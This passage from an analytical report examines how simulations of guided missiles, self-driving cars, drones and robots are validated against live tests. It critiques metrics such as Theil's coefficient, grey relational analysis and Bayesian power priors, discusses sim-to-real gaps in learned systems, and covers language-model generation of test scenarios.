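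These checks are meant to establish a simulation's credibility, which is always relative to a stated purpose, so the same model can be credible for one decision and useless for another. Ning, the Huayin engineer, defines credibility as the degree to which a simulation reflects the objective laws of the real system. His definition leaves out the purpose, but his procedure begins with it. In his example, a missile with no systematic error is fired at a target 2.3 m square. Its strikes scatter with a standard deviation of 0.7 m both vertically and horizontally, so it hits about 81% of the time. Ning calculates that the model must get the standard deviation right to within 0.05 m to estimate the hit rate to within 5 percentage points, or to within 0.1 m to estimate it to within 10 points.

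### Comparing a simulated curve with a measured one

A live flight leaves a record such as the missile's height at each moment, and the simulation produces a matching record. Engineers then need a number for how close the two are. Kheir and Holmes (1978), in *On validating simulation models of missile systems*, used Theil's inequality coefficient, a measure that the economist Henri Theil devised for forecasts. They were working with little flight data, because the rising cost of firings limited how many there were. If $x_k$ is the measured value at moment $k$ and $y_k$ the simulated one, over $T$ moments, the coefficient is

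$$U = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum (x_k-y_k)^2}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum x_k^2}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum y_k^2}}.$$

It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 at worst.

Chinese engineers often use grey relational analysis instead, partly because it is easy to calculate and doesn't need many samples. With $d_k = |x_k - y_k|$, the usual score for one simulated curve is

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{T}\sum \frac{d_{\min}+0.5\,d_{\max}}{d_k+0.5\,d_{\max}},$$

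where $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest gaps between the curves. Here 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose a missile's measured heights are 10, 20, 30 and 40 m. Model A gives 15, 25, 35 and 45 m, so it is 5 m too high throughout. Model B is right at the first three points and 2 m too high at the last.

| | Theil's coefficient (0 is best) | Grey relational score (1 is best) | Correlation (1 is best) |
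|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.084 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Model B | 0.018 | 0.833 | 0.999 |

Model A would miss most tanks, yet it gets a perfect grey relational score because a constant gap makes $d_k$, $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ all equal. The score also stays the same if every gap becomes ten times as large. Gao, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency validation method of simulation results*, warn that the standard score doesn't measure the distance between two curves and easily leads to wrong conclusions. They add a separate distance measure and apply the combination to simulations of a spacecraft product.

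Theil's coefficient responds to the distance between simulated and real values, but it also depends on where zero is set. If a missile flies 5 m above the ground and the simulated height is 6 m, the coefficient is about 0.09. If the ground is a plateau at 1,000 m and heights are measured from sea level, the same 1 m error gives about 0.0005.

Neither measure suits fast vibration, because an otherwise accurate simulation that starts shaking slightly late looks completely wrong when compared point by point. Engineers instead compare spectra, calculating how much of each signal's power lies at each frequency and testing whether the real and simulated signals agree. *Application of Maximum Entropy Spectral Estimation*, a Chinese paper on an anti-tank missile, puts a confidence interval around the real missile's spectrum. *Application of modern spectral estimation on validation for tactical missile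 simulation model* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2010) compares a simulation with flight telemetry in a similar way. The method ignores timing. A missile that shakes just after launch and one that shakes in the same way just before impact can have identical spectra, though the second is much more likely to miss.

Combining the measures seems the obvious remedy. In *Validation and Selection of Simulation Model Based on the Feature Differences*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2014) sort outputs into single figures (such as miss distance), slowly changing curves (such as position) and rapidly changing ones (such as vibration), and use different measures for each. They tried this on a simulated homing missile. One version of the model stood in for the real missile, and ten versions with other settings were the candidates. Each ran 30 times. They calculated 11 differences for each candidate, reduced them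 statistically to three numbers, and accepted five of the ten.

In their own table, Model 6, which they judged the most credible, was off by 1.80 in average miss distance and by 2.16 in its scatter. Model 1, which they rejected, was off by only 1.04 and 0.73. Nine of the 11 differences describe the flight path, so a model can score well by matching the path even if its miss distance is wrong. Model 1 looks like the better choice for predicting whether the missile hits.

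Test centers often have one live flight and hundreds of simulated ones. In a 2021 paper, Ning and five colleagues developed a measure for this case called probability relational analysis. At each moment, they calculate the share of simulated flights that lie below the live one. If the model is right, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A live missile that stays above 98% of the simulated ones is therefore a warning that the model may be wrong.

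However, the moments in one flight aren't independent. A missile with a slightly stronger motor than average will fly high all the way, so its shares will bunch near 1 even if the model is perfect. Taking one share from each of several flights would avoid this but require more flights.

Ning (2025) then asked how large an error must be for each measure to detect it, and called that size the measure's "validation resolution". He generated artificial data and made the simulated series steadily worse. The reference data had a variance of 0.709 (a standard deviation of about 0.84). The scores from grey relational analysis and correlation rose and fell, and neither measure ever detected the error. Theil's coefficient and two other distance measures detected it once the mean and the variance were each off by about 1.2. Probability relational analysis detected it when they were off by only 0.2.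 Ning was comparing his own method with others on data he had designed, but the grey relational score fails because of its formula, not because of his data.

### Hypothesis tests with few live trials

Engineers can use a standard statistical test to compare live and simulated results for a single figure such as miss distance. *Credibility assessment of simulation test for antiaircraft missile* (Wang, Tang and Ren, 2009) uses the rank-sum test, which ranks all the live and simulated miss distances together from smallest to largest. If the live ones cluster at one end, the two sets probably come from different distributions.

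When three live shots and three simulated ones are ranked by the size of their misses, the live shots can fall in the ranking in 20 ways. In the two most extreme, all three live misses are larger than all three simulated ones, or all are smaller. One of these comes up by chance 2 times in 20, or 10%, so at the usual 5% level this test can't reject any simulation, however bad. Adding simulated shots lets the test reject, but only when the difference is large, because there are still only three live shots.

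A test that finds no difference is weak evidence that none exists unless staff also work out how likely the test was to detect one. *Sample size determination method for credibility evaluation based on statistical power analysis* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2014) relates the number of samples to the size of the difference that matters, the false alarm rate and the chance of detecting a real difference.

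Suppose staff want to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 70%. If they fire ten times and accept eight or more successes, a system at 85% passes 82% of the time, but one at 70% passes 38% of the time. With 29 firings and a pass mark of 23, the figures are 87% and 19%. *Determination method of sample size for digital equipment performance evaluation* (Jia, Pan and Cheng, 2026) lists the minimum number of live trials needed to check each of six outputs of a tactical missile's digital model. The minimums range from 6 to 29, and the output that needs 29 has 85% and 70% as its two rates. These numbers are hard to reduce because even 29 firings leave a substantial chance of error.

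Plentiful data cause the opposite problem. No simulation is exactly right, so with enough samples a test will reject every one, including those whose errors are too small to matter. Staff avoid both problems by first deciding how large an error they can accept, as Ning does with his 0.05 m, and then testing whether the data rule out a larger error.

### Weighted scores from experts

Some parts of a simulation, such as the behavior of simulated soldiers, have no measurements to compare with, so engineers ask experts. In a common method, the analytic hierarchy process, engineers divide credibility into branches, and experts say how much more important one branch is than another.

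For the anti-tank missile, experts might rate the flight model twice as important as the guidance model, and the guidance model twice as important as the model of weather and smoke. The weights are then 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If the branches score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, the total is

$$\tfrac{4}{7}(0.95)+\tfrac{2}{7}(0.90)+\tfrac{1}{7}(0.20) \approx 0.83.$$

Like CICC's single grade for swarms, the total of 0.83 doesn't show the weak branch, and it would mislead anyone planning to fire through a smokescreen. Staff could set a minimum score for every branch or choose new weights for each use.

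Dou, Wang and colleagues assess hardware-in-the-loop simulations of guided weapons with another scoring method, TOPSIS. It measures the distance $D^+$ from the best value on every indicator and the distance $D^-$ from the worst, and gives the score

$$\frac{D^-}{D^+ + D^-}.$$

In the standard version, the best and worst values come from the candidates themselves, so a mediocre simulation scores well when the other candidates are poor. Dou and colleagues also monitor the simulation while it runs and compare its results with live firings. Those steps are more valuable than the score because they can contradict the experts' judgments.

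In *Research on Credibility Assessment Method for Simulation Model based on Mixed Data*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues criticize existing assessments as highly subjective and propose a verification, validation and accreditation procedure that combines data from laboratories and test ranges. *Credibility assessment of marine weather radar electromagnetic simulation models* gives a credibility figure with an uncertainty interval, so readers can at least see how firm the figure is.

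A common standard may also help. On 29 September 2025 the China Simulation Federation published a group standard on assessing the credibility of digital twins, in force from 13 October. Its drafters include the chemical defense institute of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences and the aircraft design institutes in Chengdu and Shenyang. The armed forces thus had a direct part in this standard, but not in CICC's swarm standard.

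### Pooling live and simulated shots

Even when a simulation is credible, staff must still combine its results with those of a few live tests. Suppose a missile hits with 8 of 10 live shots and 950 of 1,000 simulated ones. Counting every shot equally gives 958 hits in 1,010, or 95%, so the simulation far outweighs the live shots, as it did for the unmanned vehicle's route.

Bayesian statistics offers a way to discount the simulation. Staff treat the simulated results as prior information about the hit rate $p$, which the live shots then update. They raise the simulated evidence to a power $w$ between 0 and 1, a device called a power prior:

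$$\text{prior}(p) \propto \left[p^{950}(1-p)^{50}\right]^w.$$

The effect is that each simulated shot counts as a fraction $w$ of a live one. If staff have no other prior information, the estimated hit rate becomes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{8+950w}{10+1000w}.$$

With $w = 1/50$, the simulation is worth 20 live shots with 19 hits. The pooled result is 27 hits in 30, or 90%.

| Weight of a simulated shot | Live shots the simulation is worth | Estimated hit rate | Standard deviation (points) |
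|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.0% | 12 |
| 1/200 | 5 | 85.0% | 9 |
| 1/50 | 20 | 90.0% | 5 |
| 1/10 | 100 | 93.6% | 2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 94.9% | 0.7 |

Every row uses the same firings. If the requirement is an estimated hit rate of 85%, the missile fails with a weight below 1/200 and passes with a weight above it, so whoever picks the weight may decide the outcome. The last column is also misleading, because the estimate looks most precise where staff have trusted the simulation most.

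A fixed weight per shot creates another problem because simulated shots cost almost nothing. At 1/50 each, 100,000 of them count as 2,000 live shots, and the estimate goes back up to 95%. Dong, He and colleagues (2015) point out in *Bayesian Sample Size Optimization Method for Integrated Test Design* that a prior built from very many simulated results can be so narrow that field tests seem unnecessary, and that finding the proper weight is a problem in itself. In related work on missile accuracy, Dong sets the power from both the credibility of the simulation and the number of simulated samples, so that extra computer time alone does not produce certainty.

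Other authors choose the weight in different ways:

- *Application Research of Bayers Theorem in Accuracy Testing Assessment*, a paper on precision-guided munitions, gives each source of prior information a credibility from a consistency test and uses that as its weight.
- Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian estimation for naval gun's firing accuracy considering reliability of simulation*, also derive the credibility from test data, and report that comparative trials confirmed their method.
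- Chen, Huang and Wang, in *Success Probability Assessment Based on Information Entropy*, convert results from surrogate tests into prior information by means of entropy, a measure of uncertainty.
- *Method of Fuse Reliability Evaluation Based on Small Size of Sample*, a study of fuzes, works out an "inheritance factor" from the links and differences between bench tests and target firings, so that the bench data don't swamp the firings.

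With only ten live shots, a weight derived from a consistency test can depend on which significance level staff choose. If the true hit rate were 95%, as in the simulation, 8 or fewer hits in 10 would occur 8.6% of the time. Staff who test at the 5% level find the two sources consistent, and if they then give the simulation full weight, they report 95%. Staff who test at the 10% level find a conflict, discard the simulation and report 80%. Both levels are conventional. A weight that varies with the degree of agreement changes less abruptly, but it still comes from the same ten shots.

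A better source for the weight would be the simulation's record on earlier weapons. Suppose that in past programs the simulated hit rate typically differed from the live one by 5 points, in either direction. About 18 live shots would give the same 5-point uncertainty around 95%. A thousand simulated shots should then count as about 18 live ones, which is close to the 1/50 above, and a million should count for no more. If the simulation was nearly always too optimistic, staff should correct that bias first, because giving the simulated shots less weight only weakens their pull toward 95%. None of the Chinese methods above is reported to use such a record. To build one, test centers would have to keep and share their failed predictions.

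Simulation can also link live shots fired under different conditions. Often there is only one live shot per launch condition, which is not enough to estimate scatter. *Integral inference method for missile hit accuracy*, a Chinese paper, uses simulation to analyze all the shots together and estimate the average miss, its variance and the hit probability in each condition. The simulation provides the pattern across conditions, such as how much wider the shots scatter at long range, and the live shots provide the overall level of miss and scatter. One shot per condition will rarely reveal an error in that pattern.

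*Research on aiming methods for small sample size shooting tests*, a study of course-correcting shells, expands its data with the bootstrap, in which a computer draws new samples from the shots already fired. This is a sound way to estimate uncertainty, but a thousand samples drawn from ten shots contain no more information than the original ten.

### What recent comparisons with live data show

Few recent Chinese papers compare a defense simulation with live firings in enough detail to judge the simulation. The clearest is Ning's 2025 study, which checks two simulations of an anti-tank missile that flies along a laser beam against telemetry and range measurements from live flights. The older simulation left out the misalignment between two axes, probably those of the sight and the laser beam. The newer one includes measured values of this misalignment, so Ning calls it a mix of virtual and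 real.

Ning required the simulated position to be within 0.3 m, speed within 10 m/s and attitude within 0.5°. Both simulations passed grey relational analysis, Theil's coefficient and correlation. Only the newer one passed probability relational analysis, and Ning reports that it agreed better with the measured accuracy along the whole flight. He puts the gain in confidence at about 30% but doesn't explain how he calculated it. This is decent evidence that a simulation with a known fault can pass a lenient measure. Ning doesn't give the number of flights or make clear whether the misalignment values came from the flights he later used for the comparison. If they did, some of the agreement is automatic.

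A simulation can also meet the 0.3 m limit, which Ning took from experience, and be accurate enough for studying the flight path but far too inaccurate for estimating hits. If the same limit applied to the scatter at the target and the model predicted 0.7 m, the true scatter could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0 m. By Ning's own table, the hit rate could then be anywhere from 99% to 56%.

*GPR-based model validation method for small samples* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of live data with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that works with few samples. The paper's method fits a smooth curve with an uncertainty band to each set of records, then compares the two curves and the overlap of the bands. The example is the axial force on a flight vehicle. Ten runs of the model with a 1% strain error served as the reference for two sets of "simulations", ten more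 runs at 1% and ten at 3%. These scored 0.978 and 0.833 respectively, and the scores hardly changed when the number of samples varied between 5 and 30.

The reference data came from the same model, so the study demonstrates the method only in simulation. The score of 0.833 combines two very different results, since the average curves agreed almost perfectly (0.99) but the bands overlapped by less than half (about 0.46). Yang and colleagues weighted the curves 0.7 and the bands 0.3 because assessors usually care more about the average. With the weights reversed, the score would be 0.62. The reversed weights seem at least as defensible for a missile, because scatter largely determines its hit rate.

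All of these studies concern physical quantities such as position, force and miss distance. None of them validates a model of an image recognizer or of an intelligent opponent, and the 4M indicators don't fill that gap.

### Credibility outside the tested conditions

One objection is that these checks establish credibility only where staff have live data, while the simulation is most wanted where they have none. Li and colleagues partly accept this, stating that their method applies only when the real system's output is known. They suggest using expert knowledge as the reference in other cases, but leave this to later research.

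The objection is partly valid even for simple physics. Suppose staff have fired the anti-tank missile at 2, 3 and 4 km and want to predict its hit rate at 6 km. One model assumes that the scatter grows in proportion to the range, while the other assumes that it grows at an increasing rate.

| Range | Scatter, proportional model (m) | Scatter, accelerating model (m) | Hit rates |
|---|---|---|---|
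| 2 km | 0.30 | 0.30 | 100% and 100% |
| 3 km | 0.45 | 0.425 | 98% and 99% |
| 4 km | 0.60 | 0.60 | 89% and 89% |
| 6 km | 0.90 | 1.10 | 64% and 50% |

Within the tested ranges the models differ by at most 2.5 cm, so both would pass any reasonable measure. At 6 km they differ by 14 points.

Defenders of simulation reply that a model's credibility always depends on its stated use, and that because nobody accredited this model for 6 km, its failure there reflects misuse. This is partly right, and it is a good reason to write the limits into every accreditation. But a test center with plenty of live results at 2 to 4 km hardly needs a simulation there, and if the stated use is 6 km, staff still have to explain why results at 4 km are a guide to those at 6 km.

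They can support such a claim by validating the parts separately. Wang, Tang and Ren assess a model's credibility throughout its life, including its concept, input data and final results. If wind-tunnel tests confirm the missile's aerodynamics at the speeds it will have at 6 km, and bench tests confirm the laser receiver at that signal strength, a prediction for 6 km rests on measurements of each part. These tests don't cover how the parts act together, which is where the self-driving cars at the Tongji intersection went wrong.

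Staff can also choose live-fire ranges where the models disagree. Telling the two models apart would take about 300 rounds at 3 km, where the scatter differs by only 2.5 cm, but 20 to 30 rounds would be enough at 6 km. If staff record the prediction before firing, the result is a fair test of whether the simulation can predict beyond its data, and it is stronger evidence than a good fit to flights the engineers had already seen.

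## The sim-to-real gap for systems that learn

A few quantities, such as launch speed, crosswind and the alignment of the laser beam, largely determine where a beam-riding anti-tank missile strikes. If engineers have measured them well, their simulation can draw the target as a plain gray box, because the missile has no camera. If they then add a camera and a neural network that picks out the tank, the flight model is as good as before, but the gray box becomes a serious error, and nobody can list in advance which details of the picture the network depends on. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test driving software, similarly said that a simulation good enough for testing how a car plans and steers may be unsuitable for testing how it recognizes objects.

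The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system performs in simulation and how it performs in the world. The survey *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which has a co-author at Fei-Yue Wang's Institute of Automation, calls it the "reality gap" and traces it to lighting, textures, vehicle dynamics and the behavior of other road users. For drones, *E2E-Fly* (2026) also attributes the gap to delays and sensor noise.

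### Images and radar returns

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco drove a model car around indoor tracks in Munich and ran the same software in a simulated copy of the car and the rooms. One version of the software was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. They had trained it on nearly 180,000 samples from real laps.

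On a track with an obstacle on a bend, the network completed all five real runs and left the track in all five simulated ones. In a second room, with a different floor and background, it failed all three real runs and completed all three simulated ones. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call the first error a false alarm and the second false confidence. Because the same simulator produced both, subtracting a fixed number of points could not have corrected the results.

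The other version detected obstacles with lidar and a conventional clustering algorithm that doesn't learn. On the harder track it failed four of eight real runs and none of eight simulated ones. When the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs in both settings, so the problem was in the sensing. Errors in simulated sensor data can therefore mislead tests of conventional software too. With only eight runs in each setting, though, a split as uneven as four to none would occur about 8% of the time even if the true failure rates were equal.

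The team also drew virtual objects into the real car's sensor data, much as Liu Weiguo's augmented-reality track does. This setup produced the same number of failures as the real runs in every comparison, including four of eight on the harder track. When the real car drove on fully simulated sensor data, the lidar version failed only two of eight. These results are encouraging for mixed testing, but they come from a model car indoors.

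Radar has had less attention than cameras. The 2026 review covers 56 studies of camera perception and 10 of radar alone. A simulator might represent a truck as a single reflector with a steady return, but a real truck has many reflecting surfaces whose echoes reinforce or cancel each other. For two reflectors 2 m apart, side-on to a radar with a 3 cm wavelength, the echoes go from reinforcing to canceling when the truck turns by about 0.2°. A network trained on steady returns may classify the flickering return of a real truck as clutter.

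### Vehicle dynamics, delays and noise

The model car in Munich also steered differently from its digital twin. For the same set of steering commands, the simulated car turned with a radius of about 0.98 m in both directions, while the real one averaged 1.14 m to the right and 1.79 m to the left. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the twin's makers calibrated it on right turns. A controller trained in this simulator would steer the real car too gently and run wide, especially on left-hand bends.

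In simulators, a drone's motors often respond instantly. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of very small drones, gives a measured time constant of about 0.15 s, which means that a motor makes 63% of a commanded change in 0.15 s but only about 12% in 0.02 s. A controller that was trained with instant motors and issues a command every 0.02 s will keep increasing the thrust to make up the shortfall, and the drone will overshoot.

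Sensor noise can be just as hard to reproduce. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a controller that learned in simulation to right a fallen drone and return it to a hover. The controller also worked on a real drone, which the researchers flew ten times in each setting. The largest difference between simulation and reality was how far the drone drifted. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the optical-flow sensor, which estimates movement from a camera's view of the ground and can become highly unreliable in some conditions.

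### Other drivers, and learning from a simulator's mistakes

Suppose a car is learning to turn left across oncoming traffic and needs 4 s to clear the lane. The oncoming car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and its simulated driver brakes at 3 m/s² the moment the other car starts to turn. Real drivers take time to react, so their cars travel farther in those 4 s:

| Oncoming driver's reaction time | Distance the oncoming car covers in 4 s |
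|---|---|
| None (the simulated driver) | 36 m |
| 1 s | 46.5 m |
| 2 s | 54 m |
| Never brakes | 60 m |

Reinforcement learning, the usual method for training such a controller, has the software try many actions and adjust toward those that score well. Taking smaller gaps saves time, and in this simulator any gap above 36 m is free of collisions, so the trained car will accept a gap of 40 m. On the road, a driver who needs 1 s to react would hit the car at about 31 km/h, even though the car would get a perfect score in a test in the same simulator.

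A self-driving car trained in simulation can learn to exploit flaws in the simulator, much as a wargame program may move its vehicles from wood to wood because the simulation makes them invisible there. Hand-written software is less prone to this. Suppose five maneuvers each succeed 70% of the time in reality, but the simulator rates one of them at 90% and the other four correctly. Software that learns in the simulator will choose the overrated maneuver, and its simulated score will be 20 percentage points too high. An engineer writing a controller by hand in the same simulator might choose any of the five.

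### Fitting the simulator and varying its settings

Engineers can reduce the gap by fitting the simulator to data. *X2Real* (2026), from the Chinese robotics company X Square Robot, describes the procedure for a two-armed robot. The team recorded the real arms while people operated them remotely, replayed the same commands in simulation and measured how far the simulated hands strayed from the real ones. An algorithm then searched for the two control settings that minimized the difference, and the team checked the result on recordings it had not used in the search. The simulated and real arms agreed to within millimeters. The team cautions that the settings that best reproduce a path may not be best for tasks with a lot of contact, where the properties of the objects also matter.

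Matching a scene's appearance can matter as much as matching its physics. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports how well simulated success correlated with real success when either color matching or the physics step was removed from the simulator. Without color matching, the correlation was 0.53 for pushing a block and 0.71 for routing a rope. Without the physics step, it was 0.91 and 0.83. For packing a toy, however, removing the physics step lowered the correlation more.

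If engineers can't measure a setting, they can vary it, a method called domain randomization. For the left turn, they would choose a range of reaction times, say 0 to 2 s, and draw a new value for every practice run. The car would learn to wait for a gap of more than 54 m, which is also safe with a driver who reacts in 1 s, but it would reject some smaller gaps that would be safe with most drivers. A driver who never brakes would still endanger it, because that case lies outside the range the engineers chose.

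Randomization works on real drones. The nano-drone review reports that varying the background in training images, among other techniques, cut the mean squared error of position and orientation estimates by nearly 40% in unfamiliar surroundings. *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?* (2024) recommends fitting the simulator to the drone and randomizing only selected settings. Its controller followed a path with less than half the error of other learned controllers. The controller also included four other changes, so this approach alone may not explain the gain.

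### Adapting data, and the claim for parallel intelligence

Engineers can also adapt what a network learns in one domain, such as simulated images, to another, such as real ones. In one approach that Hu and colleagues describe, engineers train a network on simulated data, then continue training it on a smaller set of real data. Alternatively, they can train a second network to make simulated data look real. This can introduce new errors, for example if the second network erases a distant pedestrian who is still in the label. Both approaches need real data from the right setting, and an army may have few pictures of an enemy's newest vehicle.

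Hu and colleagues list several other remedies, including curriculum learning (easy tasks before hard ones) and knowledge distillation (training a small network to copy a large one). These can make training more efficient, but reordering the tasks doesn't make them more realistic.

The survey ranks parallel intelligence, Wang's approach, above all of these. In Hu and colleagues' account, ordinary transfer carries learning from simulation to reality, and a digital twin synchronizes the two but only describes the real system. Parallel intelligence also predicts and recommends, and the exchange between simulation and reality continues while both run. *Decision technologies of simulation to reality for autonomous driving* (2024), a survey in the Chinese *Journal of Image and Graphics*, has no separate category for digital twins and compares only transfer methods with parallel intelligence. According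 to its abstract, parallel intelligence narrows the gap considerably and copes better with systems that are hard to model.

In the left turn, the exchange would let engineers base the range of reaction times on data instead of a guess. They would measure how quickly real drivers brake, put those reaction times into the simulator, retrain the car and repeat. But the data would cover only situations that the car enters. Once the car waits for gaps of 54 m, it no longer collects data on what drivers do when a car pulls out 40 m ahead.

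The evidence for the ranking is thin. Hu and colleagues tabulate 11 works on parallel intelligence but don't give the size of the gap before or after any of them, and they write that the field still needs a way to quantify it. The abstract of the 2024 survey contains no measurements. The contrast with digital twins is also weaker than the ranking implies, because Hu and colleagues describe twins that keep learning from real-time data. To support the ranking, researchers would have to train the same car by each method, with the same number of real drives, and compare the results.

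### Training transfer and test transfer

Training transfers if what a system learned in simulation works in the world, whereas a test result transfers if a score in simulation predicts the score in the world. Hu and colleagues mostly discuss training, but they write of parallel testing that, because the two grounds evolve together, a virtual test can show how the car performs. Successful training doesn't establish this claim about test results. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) similarly separates measures of the gap from measures of how well a trained system copes with it.

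When simulation parameters are randomized, a learned controller can transfer well to the real system even if its simulated score is inaccurate. Suppose a drone learns to fly in simulation with motor time constants drawn uniformly between 0.05 and 0.25 s. It stays up in every run below 0.20 s and in half the runs above that, so its average score is 87.5%. If the real motors have a time constant of 0.15 s, the real drone may almost never crash, and the simulated score would be more than 10 points too low.

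A recent drone experiment is good evidence that training in simulation can transfer to real equipment. *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) reports that a controller flew a real drone through a moving gap in eight of ten flights, with a 95% interval of 49 to 94%. The researchers excluded two more flights that lacked external video. The success rate fell as the tests became more realistic, which they attribute to perception noise, differences in dynamics and the mechanism that moved the gap. A result from an easy simulation would have overstated the real success rate.

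To test only whether evaluation results carry over between simulation and reality, X Square Robot trained a robot-control network on real data alone and then ran it in simulation. Across eight matched tasks, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.74. (The 0.84 in the abstract of X Square Robot's report is for a score that gives partial credit.) The correlation was 0.96 for five general handling tasks, but the three precision tasks went badly in simulation. The robot placed a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts and in none of the simulated ones. When it fumbled in simulation, the legs of the glasses could fold, which its training had not covered.

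Even similar scores can come from different behavior. The robot put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones. It picked up the real spoon on the first try, but typically needed about ten tries in simulation. An engineer who used the simulated runs to improve the grip would be working on a fault that the real robot doesn't have.

A high correlation is compatible with very wrong rates. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports success rates for three general-purpose robot-control networks on two tasks:

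| Network | Stacking dishes: real | Stacking dishes: simulated | Storing a marker: real | Storing a marker: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 100% | 34% | 48% | 4% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 100% | 64% | 60% | 20% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% | 32% | 0% |

The correlations are 0.88 and 0.92, and the simulation never ranks a worse network above a better one. It is therefore good enough for choosing among these networks, but it would wrongly reject $\pi_0$ in a test of whether it can stack dishes 90% of the time. The correlations are also weak evidence because they come from only three networks. With so few, unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.88 about 31% of the time. *DREAM* (2026) reports higher correlations, 0.98 and 0.99, but its simulated success rates were still mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones.

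*SO-101 Bench* (2026), which tests networks on a small robot arm, found the opposite error. Every network did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 points. Of the paired runs that disagreed, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real robot. One network put an object in a bin in nine of nine simulated runs but only three of nine real ones, largely because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place. The paper recommends treating simulated success as an upper limit on real success, which is reasonable for its simulator but would have been badly wrong for the dishes and the glasses.

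*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues that a simulator should above all preserve the ranking of networks and the pattern of their failures. That standard is suitable for developers choosing between versions, but not for approving a weapon.

Test staff can still estimate a real-world success rate with a biased simulator if they run the same cases in reality and in simulation. *Sim2Val* (2025) does this for self-driving cars using control variates, a standard statistical technique. The researchers took events from real drives, replayed the first 2 s of each in simulation and continued the simulation for 8 s. As a simplified example, suppose a car succeeds in 70% of 40 real drives, 80% of the same 40 in simulation, and 85% of 10,000 other simulated drives from the same mix of situations. The 40 drives were evidently harder than average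 by about 5 points, so the corrected estimate is 75%. The simulator's bias cancels out because it affects both simulated figures.

The benefit depends on how closely the paired results agree. *Sim2Val* reports two squared correlations close to 0.5 for driving scenes. At 0.5, the best version of the correction makes 40 real drives about as informative as 80. The real drives still have to come from the situations in which the system will operate. Civilian testers can record ordinary traffic, but the PLA can pair its simulated battles only with exercises against its own troops.

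## Test scenarios written by generative models

Testers need a written scenario before they can run the same case in simulation and on a track. In *Automating Concrete Simulation Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Li and Wang (2025) put the time needed to produce one driving scenario the traditional way at 10 to 25 minutes. Since 2023, Chinese researchers have tried to speed up this work with foundation models, large neural networks that developers train on very broad collections of text or images and then adapt to many tasks. Language models such as DeepSeek are the best-known kind. Researchers use foundation models to write scenarios, generate simulated sensor data, play the people in a simulated battle, and build the simulation itself.

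### From a sentence to a runnable scenario

A description such as "a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked bus" has to be converted into a file that gives every position, speed and trigger before a simulator can run it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation Test Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Based on Large Language Models*, split this conversion into two steps. They fine-tune a language model to write a short structured description, and an ordinary program called a parser then turns that description into the scenario file. A language model that writes the whole file may include commands that the simulator doesn't support.

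For the bus, the description might put the pedestrian 3 m from the car's path, walking at 1.4 m/s and setting off when the car is 21 m away. At 10 m/s the car covers that distance in 2.1 s, about the time the pedestrian needs to reach its path, so the two meet. If the model writes 60 m instead, the file is just as valid but tests almost nothing, because the pedestrian has crossed a 3.5 m lane more than a second before the car arrives.

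Li and Wang choose these numbers in a separate step, using data mining and a generative adversarial network (one network generates examples and another tries to tell them from real ones) to find high-risk values. Their method takes 3 to 4 seconds per scenario, compared with 10 to 15 for a general-purpose language model. They report that the files are complete and match the description. *Text2Scenario* (2026), which assembles scenarios from a library of components, reports that most results came close to the user's request. These checks measure whether the program followed its instructions, so an absurd scenario would also score high if the user had asked for it.

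The main military work comes from a group at the Army Academy of Armored Forces, which surveyed the field in *A Review of Intelligent Generation of Combat Simulation Scenarios* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and described its own method in *An Automated Generation Method for Combat Simulation Scenarios* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The method starts from a prose description of an army tactical battle. Software splits the text into blocks by meaning, and several copies of a language model each extract the facts from one block, for example that a company of ten tanks defends a crossroads with one platoon in reserve. The facts go into a knowledge graph, a network that records which things are connected and how. A search program matches them to ready-made fragments of scenario files, and the language model joins the filled-in fragments together.

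In a simulation demonstration on the group's test set, the method was faster than the alternatives and got more of the scenario's elements right, though the abstract gives no figures. Accuracy here means agreement with the document, so ten tanks in the text should become ten tanks in the file. The method is useful because it saves typing, but it doesn't add situations the staff had not considered. If the officer who wrote the document forgot about smoke, the file will leave it out too.

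In an earlier paper, *Design and Implementation of Scenario Generation Based on Large Language Model* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the same group and officers from PLA units describe a system that converts a document into a scenario or adapts a stored one. They write that "practical applications" showed faster generation, more reuse and more effective simulation, but they don't say in the abstract who used the system or how they measured the improvement.

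### Generated pictures and video

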